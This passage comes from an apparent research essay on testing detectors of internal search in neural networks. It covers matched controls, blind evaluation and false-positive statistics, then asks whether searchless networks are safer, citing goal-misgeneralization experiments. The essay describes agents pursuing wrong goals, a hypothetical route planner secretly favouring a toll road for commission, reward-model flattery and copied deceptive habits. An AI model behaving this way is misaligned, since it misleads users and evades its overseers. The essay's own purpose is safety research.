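Another option is a game that needs no search. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained AlphaZero-style networks on a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and can take objects only from those. The best strategy is to take one object at a time, which makes a player's own supply last as long as possible. Within ten rounds of training, the policy network gave its highest probability to such moves. The network could play well without learning to search, but the game requires so little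 skill that it can't be used to test whether a detector responds to skill. Ordinary Nim requires more skill, but the networks learned it badly. With seven heaps, they picked the best move about as often as a random player.

A network may also be too shallow for the search in question. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied transformers that are given a list of one-way links between points and must find a route to a goal. They proved that a one-layer transformer cannot reliably find even the single point that a given point leads to, unless its size (heads × width × numerical precision) grows with the number of links. In a densely linked graph, the number of links is roughly the square of the number of points.

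A few more layers remove this protection. Ma and Sojoudi also proved that, for k of at least 3, a transformer with k layers can check before each move whether the goal is within

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six, and 4,097 with fifteen, the depth of T82. T82 cannot really look that far ahead, because the construction needs the whole graph as input and a width that grows with the number of points. A chess network receives one position and has to generate the others itself. But the result shows that a small number of layers does not guarantee a short search.

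Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for deeper networks in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens. With L layers, such a network cannot carry out a certain chain of L lookups, each depending on the one before, if

heads × width × precision ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where n is the length of the input. For two layers and an input of about 80 tokens, like the ChessBench transformer's, the right-hand side is about 1.02, so the theorem excludes no realistic network. If every token can draw on every other, around log L layers are enough for the same chain. These theorems describe how the required size grows, but they don't certify any particular chess network. A very shallow network would also be a poor match for a strong planner, as the two-layer ChessBench network was.

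Researchers could avoid labelling individual networks by comparing a series in which only the depth or the number of recurrent steps varies. The test should use only problems that all the networks solve, because deeper networks are usually also more skilled. On those problems, a search detector's score should rise as the networks get more layers or steps in which to search. Ruoss and colleagues' series of 2 to 32 layers, with the number of parameters held fixed, would be a natural place to start. But a series gives no false-positive rate unless some of its networks are known not to search.

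Finally, a slow and thorough method can certify the controls used to test a quicker method. Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained six-layer transformers to choose the next step on a route through a graph. They changed attention weights one at a time and traced which parts of the input the important ones depended on, in order to reconstruct the algorithm. They found that the network stores the set of points reachable from each point, and that each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is reachable from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer records that 5 is reachable from 1.

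Networks like these make good positive controls because they can use the sets to compare where different first steps lead. The Sokoban networks that Taufeeque and colleagues trained from different starting weights are also candidates, although a minority of them did not show clear competition between directions of movement.

Certifying a *negative* control this way is riskier. If both methods miss a search that is spread thinly over many units, the thorough method will certify a network that searches, and the quick method will get credit for failing to detect the search.

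### An imitator trained on a shortcut

Saparov and colleagues found that whether a transformer learns to search depends heavily on its training data. Networks trained on randomly generated graphs, where the goal is usually only a step or two away, did badly on longer routes. Networks trained on graphs designed to make shortcuts useless were almost perfect.

The same idea could produce imitators. Suppose they train only on graphs where the right first step is to the neighbouring point with the most outgoing links. A network can then choose correctly by counting links, without following any of them. The planners would train on graphs where the number of links doesn't predict the right step. On test graphs where the neighbour with the most links leads to the goal, both groups would give the same answers.

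Two other sets of graphs would show how the imitators choose. In the first, the best-connected neighbour leads to a dead end. In the second, all neighbours have the same number of links. An imitator that only counts links should choose the dead end in the first set and guess in the second, while a planner should do well in both.

This evidence comes from behaviour outside the matched set, so it doesn't depend on the detector. It falls just short of proof, because the imitator might have a search ability that works only on graphs like its training examples, though training would not have favoured developing one. The main drawback is limited realism, since counting links is a much narrower skill than playing chess.

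### The procedure in order

1. State the claim and the criterion. For the graph imitators, the claim might be that on at least 99% of the test graphs, the network does not choose its step by comparing where two or more first steps lead. The 1% margin is necessary because no finite experiment can distinguish a network that never searches from one that does so in one graph out of a billion. In the terms used by He and colleagues, the information distance between the two is almost zero.

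2. Make the planners and the imitators. Both have to be networks, since a detector that reads activations can't run on Stockfish. Each group should contain many networks from separate training runs, because a single pair can differ by accident.

3. Match their outputs on a stated set of inputs. The networks should agree on the chosen move and give it similar probabilities. Keeping only the inputs on which they agree can cause a problem of its own. The small ChessBench network often disagrees with Stockfish, and the positions on which they agree are probably easier than the rest. A planner network might not need to search in such positions either, so researchers should check that it still does.

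4. Match the architecture and the training data as far as possible. In the graph example, both groups can have the same layers, starting weights, number of training steps and range of graph sizes. Only the relationship between link counts and the right answer has to differ.

5. Fix the detector's threshold, using networks that will not appear in the final test. The choice of layer, probe and scoring rule should be fixed at the same time. If a detector has a false-positive rate of γ and its users try m independent versions and report the best, Kamitani and Shirakawa show that the rate becomes 1 − (1 − γ)^m, leaving aside any leakage of the answers. With a rate of 5% and 20 versions, that is 64%.

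6. Test blind. Whoever runs the detector should receive the networks in random order under code names and submit all the results before learning which are which. The test networks should then be retired, since adjusting the detector to do better on them would turn them into training data.

Fixing claims in advance is practical even for large models. He and colleagues registered claims about which components of seven language models carry out certain tasks, along with how much work they expected each test to take. They then certified 220 of the 223 claims, and 89% within the predicted range of work. They needed only one working set of components to show that a small set is enough for a task, but they also had to rule out smaller sets to show that the smallest such set in one model has exactly three attention heads. Showing that a network does no search is harder still, because it requires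 ruling out every set of components, of any size, that might carry out a search.

### What else could separate the groups

If all the planners were recurrent and all the imitators were feed-forward, a detector that only checked for recurrence would flag every planner and no imitator, and so get a perfect score without testing for search.

Kundu ran into a similar problem when testing whether Claude could identify a network's training task from its weights. He gave networks for four control tasks the same number of inputs and outputs so that their shape would not reveal the task. But the shape he chose, 8 inputs and 4 outputs, is standard for a moon-landing game that was one of the four tasks. Claude named that game in 26 of 28 runs on trained networks. When Kundu switched to 10 inputs and 5 outputs, Claude named a different benchmark with that shape in 21 of 28 runs. He had fixed the grading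 rules beforehand, but no grading rule could have made up for the choice of shape.

The remedy is to include both recurrent and feed-forward networks among the planners and among the imitators. Researchers should report the detector's results separately for each of the four combinations. Kundu also tested copies in which he had reordered the hidden units without changing what the network computes. A detector whose result changes on such a copy is responding to the order of the units, which is irrelevant.

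If planners learn by trial and error and imitators learn from labels, a detector may also pick up that difference. A network trained on visit counts may spread its probability over more moves than one trained on single best moves, which matters for any detector that uses those probabilities. Again, both groups should include each kind of training where possible.

The amount of training needs matching too. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) tested an extra training objective that seemed to cut a model's prediction errors by more than 90%, but a control model showed that longer training accounted for the improvement. In one of the study's environments, an unchanged model's planning success ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the evaluation's random seed. Attributing a difference between two networks to search therefore requires repeated runs.

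### Matched training arms in an AlphaZero study

Li, Guo and colleagues show in *When Search Teaches Style* how much care such matching takes. They studied how much a network learns from a tactical aid used in its training. The aid was a hand-written module that directed an AlphaZero-style tree search towards urgent moves, such as blocking a line of five in Gomoku or rescuing stones from capture in Go.

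They trained three groups of networks: one without the module, one where the module made urgent moves more likely, and one where it restricted the search to forced moves whenever there were any. They then tested the networks with the module on and off.

The usual comparison, between an agent that never had the module and one that both trained and played with it, would overstate how much the network learned, because most of the improvement came from the module itself. In Gomoku, the first agent found a necessary defence in 13.8% of positions and the second in 100%. When the researchers switched the module off, the networks that had trained with the strictest version found one in only 26.3%. In Go, the corresponding figures were 0.6%, 99.6% and 33.8%.

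Comparing a recurrent planner with a feed-forward imitator has the same flaw, because two things change at once. Li and colleagues could separate the effects only because they varied training and testing independently.

Their other precautions would suit a detector test. Within each random seed, all three groups started from the same weights, which the researchers verified by hashing the files. Before training, the groups' scores on 271 matched positions differed by at most three correct answers. A counter confirmed that the program never called the module in the 31,878 tests where it was supposed to be off. A similar counter could check whether a supposedly searchless agent calls an engine, as the ChessBench agent did on Lichess in positions it had already won.

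A separate program, with no access to the module's code, decided which moves were correct. The tests with the strict module turned on served as a positive control. Success in these tests was almost guaranteed, so they showed that the positions were solvable and the scoring worked. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and code before they opened the final test set, and they used that set only once.

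The study does not provide a searchless control, though, because every test still ran a tree search of 32 simulations per move, and "off" referred only to the module. Li and colleagues also measured only behaviour and did not test a detector.

Two networks can perform very differently on one set of positions and almost alike on another, so the choice of matched inputs matters. On familiar Gomoku patterns, the most strictly trained network found 47 of 271 defences, while the network trained without the module found none. On unfamiliar patterns, they found 67 and 48 of 1,500, respectively.

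### A scoring example

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector flags 18 of 20 planners, none of 20 untrained networks and 12 of 20 matched imitators. Before the test, its users thought there was a 20% chance that some other skilled network searches. The last row of the table shows a better detector, which flags only one imitator.

| Negative control | Planners flagged | Controls flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of search after a positive result |
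| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained networks | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | No finite estimate | No estimate |
| Matched imitators | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Matched imitators, better detector | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 18 | 82% |

The likelihood ratio for the matched imitators is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5. A 20% chance of search means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a chance of 0.375 / 1.375, or 27%. So a positive result hardly changes the users' opinion, even though the detector found 90% of the planners and made no mistakes on the untrained networks. With the better detector, the odds become 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, and the chance of search rises to 82%.

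A negative result from the first detector is still of some use. The detector gives a negative result for 10% of planners and 40% of imitators, so a negative result divides the odds of search by four and lowers its probability from 20% to about 6%.

Small samples make all of these figures uncertain. If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent controls is

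(1 − f)^n.

For 20 controls, this is 5% when f is 13.9%, so 0 flagged imitators out of 20 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate as high as 13.9%. At that rate, the likelihood ratio would be about 6.5, and a positive result would raise a 20% chance to only 62%. One flagged imitator out of 20 is compatible with a rate of up to 21.6%, which would reduce the 82% in the table to 51%.

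A detector needs a clean score on at least 59 controls to bring the upper limit below 5%, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05 and 0.95^58 is just over. The formula from He and colleagues gives the same number. If the true rate is zero, the information distance from a rate of 5% is −log(0.95), or about 0.051 per control. Dividing log(1/0.05), about 3.0, by this distance gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59.

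These calculations assume that the controls are independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that cases with the same shortcut or the same source of error count for fewer than their number. If results on any two controls have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty controls whose results have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only about 3 independent controls, and adding more of the same kind would never raise that number above 3.3. Twenty saved versions from a single training run are therefore much weaker evidence than 20 networks with different architectures, training data and shortcuts. Testing one network on thousands of positions doesn't help estimate how often the detector is wrong across networks.

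### How to read the results

It helps to divide the imitators into certified ones, such as networks with hand-written weights or trained on a shortcut, and uncertified ones, such as networks distilled from a chess engine. "High" and "low" in the table refer to the share of networks the detector flags.

| Planners | Certified imitators | Uncertified imitators | Untrained networks | Most likely reading |
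| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The detector responds to search, or to some difference that the matching missed |
| High | Low | High | Low | Some uncertified imitators search, or the certified ones are too unlike ordinary networks |
| High | High | High | Low | The detector responds to skill or to the effects of training |
| High | High | High | High | The detector responds to the architecture, or a probe is doing the task itself |
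| Low | High | High | Low | The detector responds to stored patterns, and a positive result is evidence against search |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The detector misses search, so its clean record on the controls means nothing |

The second pattern is the hardest to interpret, and it is the one to expect if T82 or the ChessBench transformer really does search. Suppose the 20 imitators in the scoring example were uncertified, and a share s of them had learned to search. If the detector flags those at the same 90% rate as the planners, its true false-positive rate f satisfies

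0.6 = 0.9s + f(1 − s).

If none of the imitators searches, f is 60%, as before. If half do, f is 30%, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a positive result raises a 20% chance of search to 43%. If two thirds do, f is zero and all 12 positive results are correct. The same score can therefore come from a nearly useless detector or from one with no false positives. The likelihood ratio of 1.5 is the lowest estimate in this range.

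To help tell whether the detector is right, researchers could examine the flagged and unflagged imitators separately with evidence that the detector did not use. In the graph example, they could test both groups on graphs where counting links doesn't help. If the 12 flagged networks found the route and the other eight only guessed, the detector would probably be right about all 20. If all 20 guessed, the 12 flags would almost certainly be false positives.

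## Is a network without inner search safer?

A detector that passed such a test could show, with known error rates, that a skilled network probably does no inner search. How reassuring that would be depends on how much of the danger comes from search.

### Why "no search" might be good news

In the Conjecture essay, Millidge gives the main argument that a network without inner search is safer. Millidge compares direct optimizers, which work out each answer afresh, with amortized ones, which apply a learned function. With enough computing power, a tree search can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, because it can find actions that never came up in testing. An amortized system can only extrapolate from what it learned, and Millidge thinks current networks can't do this accurately in situations very unlike their training data.

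Millidge also expects more computation during training to make an amortized system a closer model of its data. If harmful actions are very improbable in the data, a better model should produce them less often. The main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly and gives them too much probability. Progress should show the diminishing returns seen in other generative models, so sudden jumps in ability are less likely and developers could predict behaviour in new situations before release. He concludes that amortized systems are "likely much safer overall".

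He admits that this fails if training builds a direct optimizer inside the amortized function. Developers would then overestimate the system's safety. He thinks a fixed-length forward pass makes a powerful optimizer hard to build, but a language model could spread a search over many passes by leaving information in its output for later passes to use. A negative result for a single pass would not rule out such a search.

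### What the commenters disputed

One commenter objected that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. A dangerous planner's actions also form a distribution, and a network that modelled it perfectly would act like the planner. On this view, any safety comes from what the data contain and how poorly current networks generalize, and both could change.

Another commenter replied that the description does rule something out, citing Millidge's example of a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book exists in a language model's training text, so modelling that text better only makes the model better at imitating present-day speculation. This is a fair reply for pure imitation, but developers now also train language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct solutions even if no one has written them down.

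Learning by trial and error also weakens the claim about data. A third commenter pointed out that developers mostly use extra computation to give an agent trained this way more experience. If the agent finds a harmful strategy that earns reward, it will learn that strategy. Removing every such case from its experience could be as hard as removing the bad options from a planner's search.

Behaviour far from training may also be unpredictable. Scaling laws describe how error falls on data like the training data, and nobody can list all the other situations a system might meet. For example, Mészáros and colleagues could not have predicted from their chess network's ordinary test scores how rarely it would find Stockfish's best move on boards full of knights.

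Other commenters disagreed about whether amortized networks already search. One said that the space of feed-forward networks is too large to rule out direct optimizers, and that language models imitate goal-seeking people well enough to suggest something close to search. Another thought large-scale training could produce heuristics that look goal-directed without any search. A sound detector could settle this, but if the second commenter is right, a negative result is less comforting, because heuristics that can imitate goal-seeking people can also imitate people with bad goals.

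### Copying a planner with a harmful objective

Imagine a navigation planner whose owner secretly earns a commission on one toll road. The planner searches possible routes and favours those that use the road, as long as the detour is too short for drivers to notice. Someone then trains a network on the planner's routes in one city, and the network learns to give the same directions without searching.

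A correct "no search" verdict doesn't protect the drivers in that city, because the network learned answers shaped by the planner's objective. If the planner gave inspectors honest routes and the training data included their requests, the network could learn to do the same.

The planner and the network behave differently when something changes. If the owner starts earning commission on a second road, the planner can recommend that road as soon as someone updates its objective, but the network will keep recommending the first road until someone retrains it. In a new city, the planner would work out which detours drivers will tolerate, while the network might favour toll roads in general, favour roads that look like the original one, or give poor directions.

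We cannot tell which from its behaviour in the first city. Two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. Correct training labels do not remove this ambiguity. A model that learns to give the correct label does no better than one that learns to give the label a human engineer would give, as long as the engineer makes no mistakes.

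One experiment did train networks to copy an optimizer, though a harmless one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, trained transformers of different sizes to reproduce the steps of a program that minimizes a mathematical function. They split the error into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which differs from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

As the transformers grew, variance came to make up most of their remaining error, so larger copies had less of a consistent tendency of their own. That is good if the original has a good objective, but a larger copy of a harmful optimizer would presumably follow the harmful objective more faithfully.

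### Wrong goals without a planner

A network can also end up with a wrong goal when there is no planner to copy. *Malign generalization without internal search*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a lunar lander that trains only on red landing pads. It follows fixed rules, such as firing the thrusters one way if the red ground is to the left and the other way if it is to the right. Given a blue pad and a red crater, it will steer competently into the crater. A search detector should give a negative result on this lander, so a safety check that only looked for search would miss the problem.

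Hubinger replied that such examples are easy to construct in simple settings, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization, though he was unsure about this. The essay answers that fixed rules could call powerful subroutines, including ones that search. The wrong goal would then be in the rules that decide which subroutine to run.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first experiments with trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained feed-forward networks by trial and error, typically on 100,000 generated levels of a game, and then changed one feature of the levels.

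| Game | Training levels | Test levels | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | The agent ran to the end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | The agent went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | Yellow line as the goal | A red line and a yellow gem | The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases |
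| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent went out of its way to collect every key, although only chests earned reward |

In each case, the agent stayed competent but went after the wrong thing. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the agent reached the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, reached it in 55.50%. The random program does not search, so a coin score like the agent's isn't evidence of search.

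More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why training may not correct a wrong goal that rarely calls for different behaviour from the right one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour in only 1% of levels, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, which training may never correct. In their experiments with feed-forward agents, standard training produced the wrong goal until the share of levels that separated the two goals reached about 10%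 in two games and about 1% in a third.

The remedy was to train more often on levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so it trains on more of them. In the cheese game, this worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. It was less reliable in Keys and Chests, where one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best possible score badly.

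Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such wrong goals are at least predictable. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Most then trained on a second object. The researchers offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and gave each object a score such that

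Pr(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though training didn't require it. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent in the earlier maze experiment followed colour. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history alone. This gives some support to Millidge's hope of predictability, at least in small mazes where only the objects are unfamiliar.

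None of these experiments with trained agents tested for inner search. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not address learned optimizers, and the two later studies measured only behaviour. The agents had no planner to copy, but they may still have developed one. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in their main recurrent network, which learned Sokoban by trial and error, and preliminary signs of it in a separate feed-forward network that learned the same way. Similar probes of the CoinRun and maze agents would be a useful next step. For now, only constructed examples such as the lander clearly combine a wrong goal with no search.

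### Search without a single objective

Many people want to find search in a network because they hope it will reveal the network's goal. *Searching for Searching for Search* gives reasons to doubt this. One reason is that a search can compare options without scoring each one. It might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The choice would then depend on the order of the comparisons, and no objective could explain all three preferences.

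Even when a network scores its situation, the score may not explain the network's actions. The CoinRun agents had one output for choosing actions and another, the critic, for predicting reward. The critic gave its highest values next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far, leaving the places the critic rated highest. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

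The values that the Sokoban network stores for routes can mislead in the same way. The network was trained with a penalty of 0.1 per step, but the stored values ignore route length. Its preference for short routes comes from how it builds them, so someone who read only the values would wrongly conclude that it has no such preference. Taufeeque and colleagues call this mismatch benign, but a similar one could hide a more important preference.

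Hägele and colleagues found another kind of inconsistency in language models that reason in writing before they answer, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. The researchers expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their measure covers only tasks with a known target. A system can be inconsistent on hard exam questions and still steadily pursue some other goal.

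### What depends on the verdict

Finding that a network searches matters most for predicting how its behaviour might change with more computation, but only if the network can use that computation. Millidge's unlimited tree search is very different from a search that must fit within a fixed number of layers. Even the recurrent Sokoban network, which can use extra steps, gains only a little from them. Finding search in a network like this is therefore no reason to expect its behaviour to change without limit.

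The same contrast appears in two ways of using a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers. A developer can generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the language model until its first answer scores well. If the reward model overrates flattery, both methods will produce flattery. With the first method, anyone can make the problem worse after release by generating more answers to choose from. With the second, making it worse takes more training.

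Whether a network searches also affects how easily someone could give it a new goal. If it searches and keeps its objective in one place, a small edit might redirect all its skill toward a better or worse goal. That edit may not be enough, because a search also depends on heuristics for choosing which options to consider, and those may suit only the old goal. Without search, the usual way to change a goal is to retrain the network, which may not remove the old goal. In Brown and Young's experiments, preferences from the first stage of training survived the second.

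Whether a network searches only partly determines how it behaves far from its training data. *Searching for Searching for Search* suggests that a network shown not to search would generalize less well, which would make deception less likely. That is plausible for deception the network would have to work out in a new situation, but less reassuring for deceptive habits copied from a teacher. Search does not guarantee good generalization either. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, yet they had to modify the network to extend it to much larger puzzles.

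Whatever the detector's verdict, developers still have to look for harmful behaviour on ordinary inputs and test the system in situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes would lead to different actions. They also need to know how others will use the network. One commenter on Millidge's essay expected people to build direct optimizers around language models, and chess programmers already do this with policy networks. Leela's network plays far better with tree search, without any change to its weights, so a "no search" verdict on the network alone would not apply to the engine.
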